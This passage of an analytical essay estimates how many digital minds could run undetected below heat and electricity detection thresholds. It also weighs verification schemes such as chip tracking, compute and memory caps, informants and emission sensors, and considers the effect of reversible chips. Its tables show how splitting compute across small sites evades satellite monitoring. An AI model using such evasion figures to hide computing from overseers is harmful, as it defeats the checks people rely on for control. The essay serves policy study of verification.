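The remaining differences come mainly from how much detail the estimates include inside each neuron. In the figures Carlsmith collected, a very simple model of a neuron takes about 100 operations per second and a standard electrical model takes about a million. An artificial neural network that imitates a single neuron, including the branching fibres that receive its signals, takes about 10 billion. For 10¹¹ neurons, the totals are 10¹³, 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations per second. Simulating the chemistry inside the cells would take even more.

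A working figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is therefore reasonable for an AI system with human-like abilities, with 10¹³ as a low alternative. For an emulation, 10¹⁸ is a better guess, which is the high alternative here. An operator who wanted many hidden minds of any kind would choose the type that needs the least computing, but someone holding a copy of a particular person would have to run an emulation.

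### Power per mind at five levels of efficiency

For current chips, Sharma uses 10¹² operations per joule, which allows for cooling, data movement and idle time. At that efficiency, a mind in the worked case draws 1 kilowatt. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, are similar. Its computing equipment draws 946 megawatts and provides 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50%, for a total of 1.0 to 1.3 kilowatts.

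Conventional chips are projected to improve fortyfold in energy efficiency before they reach their limit, as estimated earlier, which would reduce the power per mind to 25 watts. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* puts the current growth in energy efficiency at around 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach that limit in about 11 years.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, which proves that a physical system can support a human mind on that much power. This figure doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's operations per second. It doesn't prove that a programmable computer could do the same, since a brain runs only one mind and nobody can load another into it.

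At Landauer's limit, the power needed depends on how many bits each operation erases. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits if the circuit keeps only the result. Carlsmith cites 512 bits for the most efficient multiplier design of the kind computers now use. At room temperature, erasing 512 bits releases at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, so a mind in the worked case needs 1.5 milliwatts.

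The last level is a hypothetical reversible machine that uses a hundredth of that power, or 15 microwatts per mind. The 512 steps in an operation, including the extra steps for uncomputation, would have to average a loss of no more than a hundredth of Landauer's limit per step, and no logic circuit has come close to that.

| Level of efficiency | Power per mind | Minds in 10 MW | In 1 MW | In 100 kW | In 1 kW |
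|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current accelerator | 1 kW | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| End of conventional chips | 25 W | 400,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Human brain | 20 W | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Landauer's limit, 512 erasures per operation | 1.5 mW | 7 billion | 700 million | 70 million | 700,000 |
| Reversible machine, 100 times lower | 15 µW | 700 billion | 70 billion | 7 billion | 70 million |

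The 10-megawatt column corresponds to the size of site that satellites can reliably find. Electricity records have revealed loads of around 100 kilowatts in houses, but a 1-kilowatt load is indistinguishable from ordinary household use. Each count is for one site, so an operator with ten sites could hide ten times as many minds.

### The gap on ordinary chips

In the worked case, a satellite search that finds only sites above 10 megawatts already misses up to 10,000 minds at each smaller site. Chips for 10,000 minds would cost about $200 million at $20,000 each, so only firms, governments and very rich people could afford a site of that size. One captive mind would need only one chip and about as much power as a small electric heater. If the cap is meant to prevent abuse, heat monitoring fails because anyone who can afford the chip can run a mind at home.

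Ordinary progress in chips would greatly increase the number of minds that could run undetected, even before reversible computing had any effect. At the efficiency limit of conventional chips, 400,000 minds could run on less than 10 megawatts, about the population of Iceland. Even a search that found every site above 100 kilowatts could miss up to 4,000 minds at each smaller site, compared with 100 today.

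Reversible chips would continue this trend, but the 29% saving on Vaire's test chip would raise the number of minds only from 10,000 to about 14,000. The company's long-term goal is a 4,000-fold gain. If that applied to the whole computer, it would cut the power per mind to a quarter of a watt and let 40 million minds run below 10 megawatts. This is still about 170 times the power per mind in the Landauer row, so reversible chips could allow far more minds to go undetected without getting near Landauer's limit.

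The two lowest rows are best read as physical limits on the logic alone, because a real computer also needs memory. The hard disks for the 125-terabyte state assumed earlier would draw 30 watts per mind, enough to limit a 10-megawatt site to about 330,000 minds. Memory would have to improve along with the logic before billions of such minds could share a site. The number of erasures per operation matters much less. Increasing it from 8 to 3,000, roughly the number of transistors in an 8-bit multiplier, raises the logic's power per mind from 23 microwatts to 9 milliwatts, and no instrument outside a building could detect either.

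### Changing one assumption at a time

The figure of 10,000 minds on current chips depends on several assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others.

| Change | Power per mind | Minds below 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 kW | 10,000 |
| The mind needs 10¹³ operations per second | 10 W | 1 million |
| The mind needs 10¹⁸ operations per second | 1 MW | 10 |
| It runs on 4-bit numbers at the peak speed of a 2026 chip | 40 W | 250,000 |
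| It reaches a third of the assumed efficiency | 3 kW | 3,300 |
| It runs at 1,000 times human speed | 1 MW | 10 |
| It keeps a 125-terabyte state in H100 memory | 1.6 MW | 6 |

The 4-bit case uses Nvidia's Rubin R200, for which Sharma gives a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, 25 times the working figure. The 40-watt estimate is very optimistic, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and real programs seldom reach the peak. Still, it suggests that some of the improvement could come from software that can work with less precise arithmetic.

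Faster minds are easier for inspectors to detect. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans if they had enough hardware, but an operator who wanted to stay hidden would have to give up that speed.

Memory requirements could change the result most for emulations. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding an emulation's 125-terabyte state would take about 1,560 of them, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes a larger state of 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes and, allowing for some compression, estimates that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. At a kilowatt each, these would draw 10 to 40 megawatts, so a satellite could detect a single emulation.

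This estimate is probably too pessimistic for an operator who designed a computer for the purpose. Chips that mostly hold data draw less than their full power, and some kinds of memory use less power than others. If a 64-gigabyte module of ordinary server memory drew 5 watts, the 125 terabytes for one mind would need about 10 kilowatts, and 1,000 minds would need just under 10 megawatts. But ordinary memory is slower, and moving data between chips is already a common bottleneck in brain simulations. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues report that peak computing speed has risen about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has risen only 1.6-fold. An emulation might therefore benefit less from better chips than the fortyfold figure suggests.

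Language models avoid much of this problem because many copies can share one set of trained parameters. Each copy needs separate memory only for what it is currently working on. If digital minds resembled language models, memory would add little to the worked case. If each mind learned by changing its own parameters, as a brain changes its synapses, the copies' parameters would diverge and each copy would need to store its own set.

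### If a mind needs far more computing

A mind that needs 10¹⁸ operations per second draws 1 megawatt on current chips, so only ten such minds fit below the satellite threshold and none fit below 100 kilowatts. The power needed may be even higher, because AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large tables of numbers, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that brain simulations cannot use those circuits. Without them, an H100 performs only 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the same mind would need about 15,000 chips and 15 megawatts. One team has used 14,000 graphics processors for a human-scale brain model, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues note, and even that model is far from a faithful emulation.

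The highest rate at which a single mind could still hide depends on both the threshold and the hardware:

| Detection threshold | Current chips | End of conventional chips | Reversible chips with a 4,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²² |
| 1 MW | 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 100 kW | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 kW | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

The last two columns show where reversible computing could hide a lone mind from heat monitoring. With a 10-megawatt threshold, this applies to minds that run at rates between 4 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²², which includes the roadmap's middle figure of 10²². A mind running at 10²² would draw 10 gigawatts today, more than ten times the electricity Colossus 2 uses for computing. At the efficiency limit of conventional chips, it would still draw 250 megawatts, which a satellite could easily find. If reversible computing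 were 4,000 times as efficient as today's hardware, the mind would draw 2.5 megawatts, and four could hide at one site.

If a mind requires 10²⁵ operations per second, running one on current chips would take 10 terawatts, about three times the world's electricity supply. A 4,000-fold gain in efficiency would cut that to 2.5 gigawatts. Even at Landauer's limit, with 512 erasures per operation, the mind's logic would draw 15 megawatts, so an operator could hide it from satellites only by using reversible hardware that drew less than that.

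Landauer's limit provides a physical argument against rates this high. At body temperature, 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If the brain's steps resembled those of an ordinary computer and each erased at least 8 bits, the brain could perform no more than about 10²¹ steps per second. Several experts Carlsmith consulted thought the true requirement was far below that rate. But the argument has a gap because Landauer's limit restricts erasures, not operations. Michael Frank told Carlsmith that some of the brain's processes might be close to thermodynamically reversible. Simulating a chemical reaction can also take far more operations than the number of bits the reaction erases.

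Rates above 10²¹ therefore seem unlikely for matching human abilities, but they are harder to dismiss for a faithful emulation of a particular person. At most of the plausible rates, an operator wouldn't need reversible computing to avoid detection by today's satellites. Better detection would make it more important. If inspectors could find every load above 100 kilowatts, reversible computing would determine whether a mind could be hidden at rates starting from 4 × 10¹⁸, which is close to the high alternative for an emulation.

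### How far thresholds would have to fall

To keep the number of hidden minds at a site constant, the detection threshold has to fall as fast as the power per mind. With energy efficiency rising 40% a year, it would have to halve about every two years. In the worked case, the thresholds would be:

| Hardware | To find any site with 10,000 minds | With 100 minds | With one mind |
|---|---|---|---|
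| Current accelerator | 10 MW | 100 kW | 1 kW |
| End of conventional chips | 250 kW | 2.5 kW | 25 W |
| Reversible chips, 4,000-fold gain | 2.5 kW | 25 W | 0.25 W |
| Landauer's limit, 512 erasures per operation | 15 W | 0.15 W | 1.5 mW |

If conventional chips became as efficient as they can get, finding 10,000 minds running on them would require a search 40 times more sensitive than today's satellites allow. A hundred minds would draw 2.5 kilowatts, about a third of what an ordinary house in Al-Wafra uses. One mind would draw 25 watts, about as much as a light bulb, and anyone searching by heat or electricity use would have to distinguish it from every other appliance in the country.

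For minds that need 10¹⁸ operations per second, all these thresholds are a thousand times higher. Satellites could find any site with more than ten such minds today, and any with more than 400 once conventional chips stop improving. To find sites with more than ten at that point, they would have to detect loads of 250 kilowatts. Reversible computers 4,000 times as efficient as today's chips would reduce the load of ten such minds to 2.5 kilowatts.

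## Evidence of hidden computing that does not depend on heat

To find a single mind running on the best ordinary chips, a search by heat or electricity would have to pick out a load as small as a light bulb's. The fifth premise of the case against thermodynamic detection is that no other evidence makes up for this difficulty. The main proposals for verifying AI agreements count against that premise, because none of them relies mostly on heat. They call for tracking chips from the factory, inspecting known sites and encouraging insiders to talk.

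### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking AI chips is better than searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Inspectors would also waste effort on buildings with no AI chips, because more than 80% of the industry's electricity goes to other work, and some of the buildings run classified government networks. Chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make them. They would still monitor data centres, and think that might be enough for a domestic regulator.

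A few companies control key steps in making AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives this concentration as one reason to base verification on hardware. Another is that governments can restrict access to chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

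Koopmanschap and Barten compared how well three kinds of control would keep working if violations needed less computing. Control of known sites holds up best. Inspectors can check each chip's work with cameras, power meters and repeat runs, and can cut power to the whole building if doubts remain. Smaller sites make this more expensive but no less reliable.

Controlling the supply of new chips remains nearly as effective, whereas searching for hidden sites is the first method to fail. Inspectors would follow each chip through testing and packaging to a monitored site, and governments could halt production at any factory they could not monitor. However, stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed falls.

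If supply control worked, inspectors would need to search only for chips sold before the rules began. Koopmanschap and Barten still think the whole system depends on this search, because without it inspectors see only the computing that owners choose to show. Their comparison leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and covers only specialised AI chips. The second limit matters more for digital minds than for AI treaties. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but if a mind needs only 10¹³ operations per second, the low estimate, one gaming graphics card could run it.

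### Chips without a known owner

Many advanced AI chips are already outside any tracking system. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

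Most of those million are probably in ordinary businesses that have never published their purchases. But in the worked case of 10¹⁵ operations per second, they could run a million minds while drawing about a gigawatt in total. An operator would need just over 100 sites to keep each site below the satellite threshold.

Even a good register would miss some chips. If it covered 20 million chips and missed one in 10,000, the 2,000 missing chips would be of little use for training a frontier model but could run 2,000 minds. Chip tracking is therefore much better at preventing a large hidden population than at protecting every individual.

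### Several independent checks

Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would combine six layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power draw and other physical quantities
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each of the six layers should be able to verify compliance without the others, so a violator would have to defeat them all. Satellite and infrared images are only a supplement in this scheme, because a determined state could evade them.

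Most of the technical layers start from a known site. For hidden sites, Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They also consider chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed regularly, which would make a stolen chip useless anywhere. Today's chips are probably not secure enough for that. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for hardware checks between rival states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. A government policing its own citizens would face weaker opponents and might manage with less security.

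Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they would probably exempt small owners. They doubt that verification can hold back a given AI capability forever, since chips and algorithms keep improving, so they would use the delay to prepare defences. That makes sense for a danger such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it does not help a mind that somebody is abusing inside a sealed computer, because outsiders have no way to defend it.

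### What reversible chips would do to chip tracking

None of these proposals appears to discuss reversible chips, so the effect of such chips on chip tracking has to be inferred. A register would count a chip however little electricity it used. Reversible computing could help the monitor at first, because an operator who cuts heat by slowing the clock has to buy many more chips for the same amount of computing. As long as few firms sell reversible chips, an order for 100,000 of them would attract attention. Purchases of superconducting inductors and refrigerators would also be unusual. There is also no large stock of reversible processors with unknown owners, so a register could cover them from the first sale.

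Such an advantage can disappear when the technology becomes common. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 14 to 17 countries can build the pressure-resistant hulls for underwater data centres, and that perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Monitors could watch the shipyards and ships, but the advantage would shrink if many yards began to mass-produce hulls. Likewise, if reversible chips became standard in phones and laptops, buying them would no longer be suspicious, and a register of buyers would have to include almost everyone.

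Reversible chips might also come from a wider range of factories. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow because fast processors need the smallest transistors. An adiabatic chip that runs slowly needs transistors that leak very little, which older manufacturing processes can often provide. Vaire made its Ice River chip with a 22-nanometre process, which is several generations behind the newest and available at far more factories than can make an H100. However, chips made with older processes would be larger and move more energy in each cycle.

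Secret chip factories are a more distant problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think such factories cannot make frontier AI chips today, and that even when they can, a factory will be easier to find than the computing site it supplies. Scher and Thiergart add that superintelligent AI might invent ways of making chips that bypass the existing supply chain.

Reversible computing would make power meters less useful at known sites, where Baker and colleagues would use them to look for electricity use that the declared work does not explain. In a 100-megawatt data centre, a hidden reversible computer drawing 1 kilowatt would add one part in 100,000, too little to separate from normal variation. Because adiabatic circuits charge their wires in every cycle, their power draw would also reveal less about what they were computing. Inspectors could avoid both problems by counting machines or reading the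 data passing between them.

### Informants, network traffic and emissions

People can report a hidden site however little power it uses, and large AI projects involve many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini, excluding the staff who built the data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers drafted one of the proposed treaties, has examined secret training runs spread over many small sites. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Nobody could guarantee that all those technicians would keep quiet.

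Someone who already has a copy of a digital mind needs no training run and perhaps no accomplices who could report them. Reversible hardware would remove some witnesses, such as cooling contractors, although its extra chips might need more people to install and repair them. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of human informants. They suggest that developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A captive mind might also report its own captivity if it had any connection to the outside, so its captor would have a reason to isolate it.

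Monitoring network traffic doesn't depend on heat either, but it is mainly useful at known sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the internet for evidence of what its computers do, but explicitly excludes undeclared computers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building, and that the little traffic that leaves is easy to disguise. A sealed simulation would not need an outside connection, unlike minds that worked for outside customers.

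Sensors near a building can pick up noise, vibration from fans and compressors, and electromagnetic emissions from the computers. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, because their range is too short for a wide search. Noise and vibration would mostly fade as heat fell, since the site would need less cooling. A superconducting computer would be an exception, because its refrigerator makes noise.

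The hum of an underwater site shows how quickly the range could shrink. Its transformers produce a steady tone at twice the mains frequency, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect a site of 150 to 200 megawatts. In shallow water, they calculate the loss of sound in decibels as

*loss = 15 log₁₀(distance in metres)*

If the sound power fell in proportion to the electrical power, a hundredfold cut would make the hum 20 decibels quieter. The detection range would then shrink by a factor of about 20, to between 250 metres and 1 kilometre. A listener would also have to distinguish the hum from the same tone produced by ships, wind farms and pumping stations.

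Reversible computing might reduce a computer's electromagnetic emissions less than its heat. An adiabatic chip's resonator keeps energy circulating at one steady frequency, and emissions at a steady frequency are easier to recognise than the irregular emissions of an ordinary processor. But the chip loses any energy it radiates, so designers would try to contain it, and manufacturers already shield electronics to prevent interference. Nobody appears to have tested whether a reversible computer would be easier or harder to detect this way.

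### Limits on hardware instead of watts

Governments could also limit hardware directly, whatever its power use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s at a declared, monitored site. Each country would have 120 days to list its clusters and would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved the chips. The limit would also apply to more efficient chips because it is based on computing capacity.

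MIRI later added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100 chips, to make secret training across many small clusters harder. In a simulation, this limit nearly doubled the cost of such a project and required five times as many sites.

In the worked case, 16 digital minds could run unmonitored under the computing limit, or about 1,600 if each needed 10¹³ operations per second. An emulation that needed 10¹⁸ operations per second at normal speed would exceed the limit about sixtyfold, but it would fit easily if run at a thousandth of that speed. It would still exceed the memory limit, since its assumed state of 125 terabytes is about 100 times that limit. A memory limit could therefore help to count slow minds, which thermodynamic detection cannot do. But the rule covers only the memory of AI chips, and a slow mind could be stored in ordinary server memory. Extending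 the rule to all memory would also cover many businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

The draft is less clear about unusual hardware. Its definition of an AI chip covers only chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Ice River's process would qualify, but superconducting circuits and adiabatic chips from older factories probably would not. However, the drafters explain in their notes that they use a cluster's total computing capacity as the criterion because no sharp line separates AI chips from others. They would require monitoring for any cluster above the limit whose chips could train or run AI. Regulators could clarify this by removing the reference to manufacturing processes from the definition.

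These limits would burden lawful owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected, but a small company might have to move its chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. The treaty's drafters think this is acceptable because cloud customers already use chips remotely. They acknowledge that a government could misuse centralised chips and monitoring for authoritarian ends.

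Protecting every captive mind would require a much lower limit, at or below a single H100, which would also cover powerful home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think doing so would be morally undesirable in any case. Monitoring would be especially intrusive where lawful digital minds lived on those computers, because an inspector might have to look at the minds' thoughts to find out what was running.

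### Registering efficient chips

None of these proposals includes the narrower option of registering only chips that are both unusually efficient and powerful enough to run a mind. Such a register would cover the machines that heat monitoring is most likely to miss. It would also burden the people with the best reasons to buy them, such as data-centre operators trying to reduce their electricity use and laboratories building quantum computers. The definition of "unusually efficient" would need regular updates, because if ordinary chips kept improving by 40% a year, they would pass a threshold of ten times today's efficiency in about seven years.

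Regulators could also require reversible chips to have expiring licences from the start, which would avoid replacing millions of chips later. But whoever issued the licences could shut down lawful computers and any lawful minds running on them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, which would reduce the risk of abuse without removing it.

The most drastic option would be to restrict research on reversible computing. The draft agreement would already prohibit some AI research that could make verification harder, and a government could apply the same reasoning here. That would be hard to justify, because society would give up a way to save energy to protect a monitoring method that can already miss thousands of minds on ordinary chips.
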